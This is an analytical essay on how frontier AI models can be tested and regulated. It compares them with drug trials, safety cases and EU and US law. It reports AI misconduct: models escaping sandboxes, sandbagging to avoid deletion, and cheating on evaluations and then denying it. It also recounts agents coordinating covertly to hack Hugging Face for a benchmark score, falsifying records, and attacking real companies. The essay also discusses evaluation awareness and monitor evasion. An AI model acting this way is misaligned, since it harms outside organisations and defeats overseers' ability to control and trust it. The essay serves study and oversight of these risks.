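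Misalignment is much harder to define as a countable harm. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer and users did not intend, and in the worst case it would hide them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

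### The arithmetic of rare harm

A trial in which no patient suffers a particular harm doesn't show that the drug never causes it. If the drug harms each patient independently with probability p, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. For small p, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients is harmed, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 of them could suffer the harm without contradicting the trial. Drug regulators can accept this risk because each injury affects one person and post-market surveillance can catch some of the harms the trial missed.

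An AI developer can run far more tests than a drug company can enrol patients, but people also use a popular model far more often. Three million independent runs without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 1.6 in a million. At a billion uses a day, a limit of one in a million still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. That would be an excellent record if the failures were wrong sports results, but a terrible one if they were break-ins to hospital computers.

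Showing that a model should fail no more than once in N uses takes 3N test runs without a failure. If a model is used a billion times a day, showing that it should fail no more than once a year would take about 1.1 trillion runs, or three years' worth of use. Testing for one failure in a million uses would take three million runs. If each run were a long task that cost $10, those three million would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford, while the 1.1 trillion would cost $11 trillion.

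The runs also have to be independent, and repeated AI tests often aren't. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 test situations and runs each one 3,000 times. If the model always does the same thing in the same situation, the three million runs amount to only 1,000 tests, and finding no failures can't rule out failure in one situation out of 333. Patients in a trial already differ from each other, but someone has to invent each new situation for a model or copy it from real use. People who want to misuse the model will search for situations the testers missed.

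### When the product recognises the test

Safety testing assumes that a product behaves the same way in a test as in use. Regulators of ordinary products have occasionally been wrong about that. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the European Union later made road tests compulsory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model can learn in training to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it.

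Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it is now common. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, often before release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Despite that figure, the tests may still be useful, depending on how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it does so just as often, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests might still be typical. If it does so much less often, most of the tests would show only how it behaves when it thinks somebody is watching. Only 40 of 1,000 tests would show how it behaves otherwise, and finding no failures in those 40 would rule out only failure rates above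 about 7%.

Testers can't rely on models to mention their suspicions that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes UK AISI's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audits, internal readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

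These percentages don't form a single trend because they come from different methods. The 43% is more worrying than the 96% in one respect, because it concerns suspicion that seems to have affected the model's behaviour. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, provides some evidence on direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it. Tests are therefore more likely to understate a model's harmful behaviour than to overstate it.

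### Fewer escapes from a weakened sandbox

Anthropic put its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

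The drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% means very little, since testers would need roughly 120,000 independent runs of each model to reliably detect a real difference of that size. The reason for the drop is less clear. Anthropic may have trained the models to respect limits, or the models may have become better at detecting tests. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

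If UK AISI's 96% also applied to these scenarios, the 3.1% could come from a model that never left the sandbox when it suspected a test and left it 78% of the time when it didn't. This is the most extreme case consistent with both figures, not an estimate. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing separate rates for runs with and without signs of suspicion.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

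Since 2025 Anthropic has published reports that use tests and other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In a March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a regulator deciding before release wouldn't have.

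In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report, which covered models as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again thought the company was probably right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

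A safety claim that depends on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. A drug company would have the same problem if it showed that its pill was harmless because the dose was low, then planned to raise the dose every few months.

The review's conditions also differed greatly from those of a drug approval. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. FDA reviewers can reanalyse individual patients' records, and a drug's sponsor can't veto their conclusions.

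### Copies, reruns and a view inside

AI testers have some advantages over doctors running clinical trials. They can put copies of a model in the same situation and change one detail at a time, whereas a trial cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. Testers can also keep a complete record of every run and review it later. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The search found the four cases that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

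About 98% of the 481 million runs showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. The search also depended on one Claude model to recognise the misconduct of others. Still, a drug regulator would welcome a search like this.

Access to a model's internal workings may matter more than the ability to rerun it. Apollo Research (2026) asks for outside evaluators to have this "white-box" access to counter evaluation awareness. Testers can then look for the internal activity that accompanies evaluation awareness, suppress it and run the same situation again, as Anthropic did with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. If the behaviour stays the same, the original result becomes more credible. But testers may find only part of the relevant activity, and suppressing it may change other things about the model.

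Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler, but this method may be becoming less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Testing for dangerous skills

Tests of what a model can do give stronger evidence than tests of what it intends to do. A model that completes a difficult computer break-in during a test has the skill to do it, whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call "sandbagging". IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion,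 although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Developers can guard against sandbagging by training a copy of the model to do as well as possible on the dangerous task.

Cheating distorts scores in the other direction. UK AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers or working around network restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models admitted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because the automated monitor may have missed some. Such tests can also be dangerous to run. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began with a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps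 in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Developers are also running out of tests that are hard enough. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, concerns whether Anthropic's models could automate research to a dangerous degree. The models had reached the top of the scale on the relevant tests, so the company's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR agreed that the risk was very low but didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion. By November, METR was more concerned. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities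 are improving rapidly*, add that models' AI R&D abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Safety cases

Some industries have never been able to rely on trials. Nobody can build 3,000 nuclear reactors to measure how often they melt down. Aviation standards allow a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through flight tests that an airliner meets this standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years.

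Engineers instead make a structured argument that a system is safe. British nuclear operators must submit a safety case, in which they use evidence to argue that a plant is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Aircraft makers similarly calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. If each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit of once in a billion. This result depends on the assumption of independence. If 1% of failures come from a shared fault that disables both computers, the rate rises to about once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit.

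A safety case can also end up justifying what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had failed to identify the danger. In a 2009 inquiry, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave blamed this partly on a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Boeing's assessment of MCAS on the 737 MAX likewise depended on mistaken assumptions about pilots and flying conditions.

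Anthropic has moved towards this method. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk from its models in the summer of 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more formal and sets out numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present in all situations without Anthropic having noticed it. Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Anthropic also lists ways it might be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

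If, purely for illustration, there were a 2% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it, the chance of a badly misaligned model that the safeguards don't contain would be 0.8%. British nuclear regulators, by comparison, expect the risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below about 1 in 100,000 a year at any site. The two figures aren't equivalent, because an uncontained model might lack the skill to cause a catastrophe, so the risk depends heavily on the model's capability. The safeguards and the tests may also share a fault, like the two flight computers, since a model deceptive enough to pass its alignment tests would probably be better than most at evading monitoring.

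Cotra doubts that anyone can properly verify such arguments yet, because the companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could judge it. This objection to safety cases is convincing for now. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves will fail because they have decades of failure records, but no such records exist for deception by AI models. A safety case still has a clear advantage over a list of test scores because the developer has to state its assumptions, which critics can then attack.

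### Which risks can a regulator test for?

Before release, a regulator could reasonably require developers to measure how often a model fails in frequent, visible ways, such as making factual errors or refusing harmless requests, and to compare the results with those of the previous model. It could also test for dangerous skills. If a copy of the model trained specifically for a dangerous task still fell well short of success, that would be good evidence that the model lacked the skill. Independent testers would make these results more credible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the US government's classified tests of hacking ability because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

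Safeguards against misuse are only partly testable. Experts can attack a model's filters for a few weeks and report what got through, but millions of users will have much longer to try. Harms that arise when many people or AI systems use a model at once will mostly appear only after release.

No existing test can show that a model capable of causing a catastrophe would never choose to cause one. The failure may be too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. A model that can detect when it is being tested could also pass every test, just as harmful products passed as often as good ones in the earlier approval example. For such a model, a regulator would have to rely on containment, security and monitoring, or refuse permission until inspection methods improved.

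Those precautions matter from the start of internal deployment. Based on a pilot assessment of several companies earlier in 2026, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the current practice of assessing a single model at its public release.

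## Incidents inside AI companies before release

The claim that an AI model could harm outsiders before its release used to rest mainly on reasoning and small simulations. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The most damaging attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

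According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began during training on 8 May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet needed files from the internet but OpenAI had blocked access. The agent tried and failed to get around the block through an internal service that supplied it with software. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same service asking whether any other agent had a file it lacked. More agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet.

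Around that time an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

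The agents already had administrator control of the software service, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. Security staff discovered the intrusion the next day, took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders handling the response still didn't understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had rebuilt the message board and regained internet access.

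On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 of the company's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for systems including its internal messaging. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies.

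Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to skip the hacking and still produce the secret codes that counted as answers. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked.

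OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents' cheat would already have worked when they broke into another company's systems to improve on it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, but more than 90% of those already active on the board joined in.

The internal-only model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents, caused most of the damage. In a summary of the full report, Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that required approval only for release would not have applied to the internal-only model.

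Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents taking over part of its research network. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July and published its full technical report on 26 August.

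### Why nobody stopped it

OpenAI first saw the message board more than six weeks before the attack. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, several groups had seen part of the problem, but the people who needed to understand it had not put the parts together. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different one.

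The account of the missed warnings also comes from OpenAI alone. The outside investigators spent six days on its premises and read about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them with the help of AI. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and excluded the earlier training, the safeguards and its own response. It could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that they stand by their conclusions. But they admit worrying that their report might deter other companies from inviting outsiders in, whereas American air accident investigators don't need an airline's invitation.

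### A result published against instructions

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn a different internal model after its staff tried using it for research. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), researchers asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task taken from a public contest. They told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post on a public website, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

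OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The idea was useful and nobody was hurt, but a dangerous idea could not have been taken back either. OpenAI's model was doing ordinary research and had not been told to hack anything.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions, because individual actions could look harmless. It then restored limited access. In replays of earlier misconduct, the new safeguards caught considerably more, but not all, of the unwanted actions. OpenAI's usual tests had missed these failures, and it found them only by using the model. This is a good reason to introduce a model gradually and to treat its first internal use as part of the experiment.

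### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later found a fourth incident, from January. In every case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

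Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained several hundred rows of data from a working database and deleted some records. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued in all four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran the program, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. When Anthropic reran that case, the model usually continued.

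In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. Anthropic has since retracted that explanation. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about the consequences.

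The first account unsurprisingly needed correcting, since it appeared a week after the review began. But a regulator that relied on a company's prompt report and never followed up would have recorded the wrong cause. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. Government testing doesn't remove the danger either, since UK AISI reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

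### How much of the research AI does

Developers increasingly use AI agents to build the next models, so agents have access to research systems every day, not only during tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them, and 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. The median researcher's use of agents would cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

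Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents. People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but by GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

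Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Business Standard's account of the company's filing to sell shares to the public (*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code went into use without human changes (Infobae, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026). Writing code is different from directing research, and Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and that more than 30,000 agents were at work in the company at any one time (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

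The companies reporting these figures sell coding agents and benefit from making them look productive. But even if the true shares were half as large, AI would be doing a substantial part of the work. Neither company says it has reached full recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI says it doesn't know how to do so safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

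### How an error could reach the next model

Claude also produces training data and helps run Anthropic's evaluations and safety audits. A mistake in any of this work could affect the next model. Suppose an agent writes training problems, and one kind can be solved by cheating. A model that cheats gets the reward, so training strengthens the habit. If nobody notices, that model may then write problems and tests for its successor. Engineers can't fix the habit like an ordinary software bug, because no single line of code contains it.

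OpenAI's investigation found the first part of this process. During training, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got access to the original and copied it, and the scoring program rewarded the copy. Agents tried to probe forbidden parts of the system more often over the course of one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Agents that had trained while the first message board existed also set up the second. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator control using access keys they found in files left by earlier agents. The keys had passed from one model to another without any training.

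An AI monitor helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. People may miss errors too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

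A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much the checks matter. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious hidden flaw, and inherits any flaw its predecessor had. If nobody removes flaws, the chance that the tenth model has one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If developers find and remove 90% of inherited flaws before each new model, the chance settles at about 5.5%. Real models do not inherit flaws this predictably.

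None of these incidents shows a mistake in AI-written research passing into a later model and then harming an outsider, and nobody has yet documented such a case. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its successive production models, which is some evidence against inherited error. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company also judged Claude's code to have improved, from somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 to about as good by mid-2026. Inherited error is still a plausible risk, and it grows as people check less of the work.

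### How strong the evidence is

These incidents prove that a model can harm outsiders before release, but not how often it happens. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, aren't a failure rate for models in general, because the result depended on which tests had an open connection by mistake. The company's first search also missed the runs that contained the January incident.

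OpenAI has published no comparable total. METR says the company launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests. The 700 agents that attacked would be 3.5% of 20,000 or 0.8% of 90,000. Neither percentage predicts the chance of another attack, because the agents recruited each other, making this statistically closer to one event than to 700. It is also hard to compare developers by the number of incidents they disclose, because a company that never searches its records will have none to report.

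Most of the serious harm occurred in tests that told models to hack something, with the usual safeguards switched off and, at OpenAI, far more computation per task than customers get. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This is a strong reason not to assume that a customer's chatbot would behave this way, but it is less reassuring about research inside the company, where staff often work without those safeguards. The message board, by contrast, began during ordinary tasks, when agents needed a missing file.

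The damage was limited. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and nobody has reported an injury. The agents were trying to raise their test score and showed little sign of trying to deceive people, though they did try to deceive the automatic scorer, and some falsified parts of their own records. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, nevertheless calls the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and says it might be the last one. The evidence best supports a narrower warning, that developers can lose control of what capable agents do on the developers' own computers and fail to notice for days or months.

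A law requiring more safety tests could worsen this problem if it ignored the conditions in which companies run them. To learn whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, preferably without safeguards that would hide its abilities. An approval regime would therefore need rules for the test site as well as the test.

### A test flight or a laboratory leak

Aircraft makers also expose outsiders to danger before they sell an aircraft. In 1952 a prototype fighter broke up during a display at the Farnborough air show in England, and the wreckage killed 29 spectators. Everyone there knew at once which aircraft had failed. The danger also came at a planned time and place, so later organisers could keep aircraft further from the crowd. American experimental certificates reduce the danger in a similar way.

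A laboratory leak is usually harder to see. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS, apparently from virus that their laboratory wrongly believed was inactivated. Weeks passed before the authorities recognised the outbreak. Nine people caught the disease, and one researcher's mother died.

The leak is the better comparison for the AI incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't plan to expose anyone and thought they had contained the danger, but a barrier failed without their knowledge. In the OpenAI incident, the victim discovered the attack first. Preventing a repeat depends mainly on strong containment, constant monitoring and prompt reports of small failures, which are the tools of laboratory safety. A permit for each experiment could require these measures but wouldn't replace them.

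The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Unlike a virus, OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses and shared what they found, so a barrier that had held for months could fail as soon as a more capable model tried it. But a virus keeps spreading after the laboratory closes, whereas developers could shut down the models in these incidents because the models still ran on computers the developers controlled. The developers would lose that advantage if a model or a thief copied the model's weights to other computers.

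### Existing law

A developer whose model breaks into another company's computers is already subject to ordinary law, whatever AI laws require it to report. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, so it would be difficult to apply to a company whose staff neither ordered the intrusion nor knew about it. A victim could more naturally claim negligence, arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The warnings at OpenAI from late May onwards would support that argument. But American courts often refuse compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

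Companies that sell shares must also tell investors about serious risks. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have already behaved in unintended ways, including "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". This is stronger evidence than a blog post because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

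Civil liability works better for these cases than for a catastrophe, because the developers can afford to pay for damage this small. But victims can't sue over attacks they haven't noticed, and the organisations in Anthropic's cases learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic looked for them and reported them. Liability gives developers a reason to contain their models, but it may also make them less willing to search old records carefully for past intrusions.

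## What current AI laws and government orders cover

Lawsuits over AI intrusions rely on law much older than AI. The European Union and three American states have also passed laws for frontier models, and in 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of these models without a new law. The four laws require developers to assess risks, publish or file documents and report certain incidents, and these duties begin at different stages. None of the laws requires a developer to get permission before training, using or releasing a frontier model.

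| Stage | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | US executive order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Notice to the European Commission for the largest models headed for the EU market | A published framework for managing risk | No public rule |
| Tests before any use | Largely exempt as research | Covered only by the framework | No public rule |
| Internal deployment | Disputed | Risk assessments, with summaries for the state | No public rule |
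| Release | The developer's own risk assessment; no permission needed | A published report; no permission needed | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days beforehand |
| Afterwards | Incident reports, investigations, fines, withdrawal | Incident reports; in Illinois, yearly audits from 2028 | No public rule |

### European product law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grew out of European product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. The first draft, from 2021, regulated AI by its use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that general-purpose models cut across these categories, as Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Negotiators added requirements for the models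 themselves before they agreed on the law in December 2023. The first draft was close to the position that Andrew Ng defended in the US Senate in 2023, but the negotiators decided that rules on uses were not enough.

Under the EU's AI Act, any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documents for regulators. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to do serious harm across the European market. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of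 learning that it will. For example, a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate over 100 days would reach the threshold on day 20. The developer would know this when it settled the plan, so it might have to notify the Commission before the run began.

Once a model qualifies, its developer's duties run from the start of pretraining, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. In this respect the Act starts earlier than American drug law. But the developer only has to notify the Commission and doesn't have to wait for an answer, as a drug's sponsor must after filing an IND.

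The Commission also decided that someone who alters another company's model takes on duties of their own only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, an amount of computation only a large company could afford. The rule spares thousands of small businesses, but it also exempts anyone who spends $200 to strip the safeguards from a published model.

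Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, including before release. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, adds that it can require a developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers resemble those of an agency that recalls faulty devices, because a developer may start selling without prior approval and the Commission has to find a reason to stop it.

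In late August the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information about systemic risk. They went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'unreleased AI models' enter the law's field of view", 2026). The Next Web reported that the unit holding the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, or about one for each company that received a request.

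### Models that nobody sells

Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it. The duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market, and the Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. A developer that keeps a model to itself can therefore argue that it has no duties. Huxiu's commentary describes this as a structural gap, left by lawmakers who had in mind finished models being supplied to customers.

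*Article 2*, which sets the Act's scope, adds two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to the Act's preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), both exemptions are meant to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

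The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the simulation.

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act may well cover internal deployment all the same. The argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with software that lets it do things. The Act applies to a system once a developer puts it "into service", which can include the developer's own use of it in the EU. According to the preamble, when a developer builds its own model into a system it puts into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. A model that developers use internally is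 normally part of a system, because it needs tools, permissions and access to files to write code or run experiments. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a weak, specialised model inside a company's internal software but not a frontier model in the same position.

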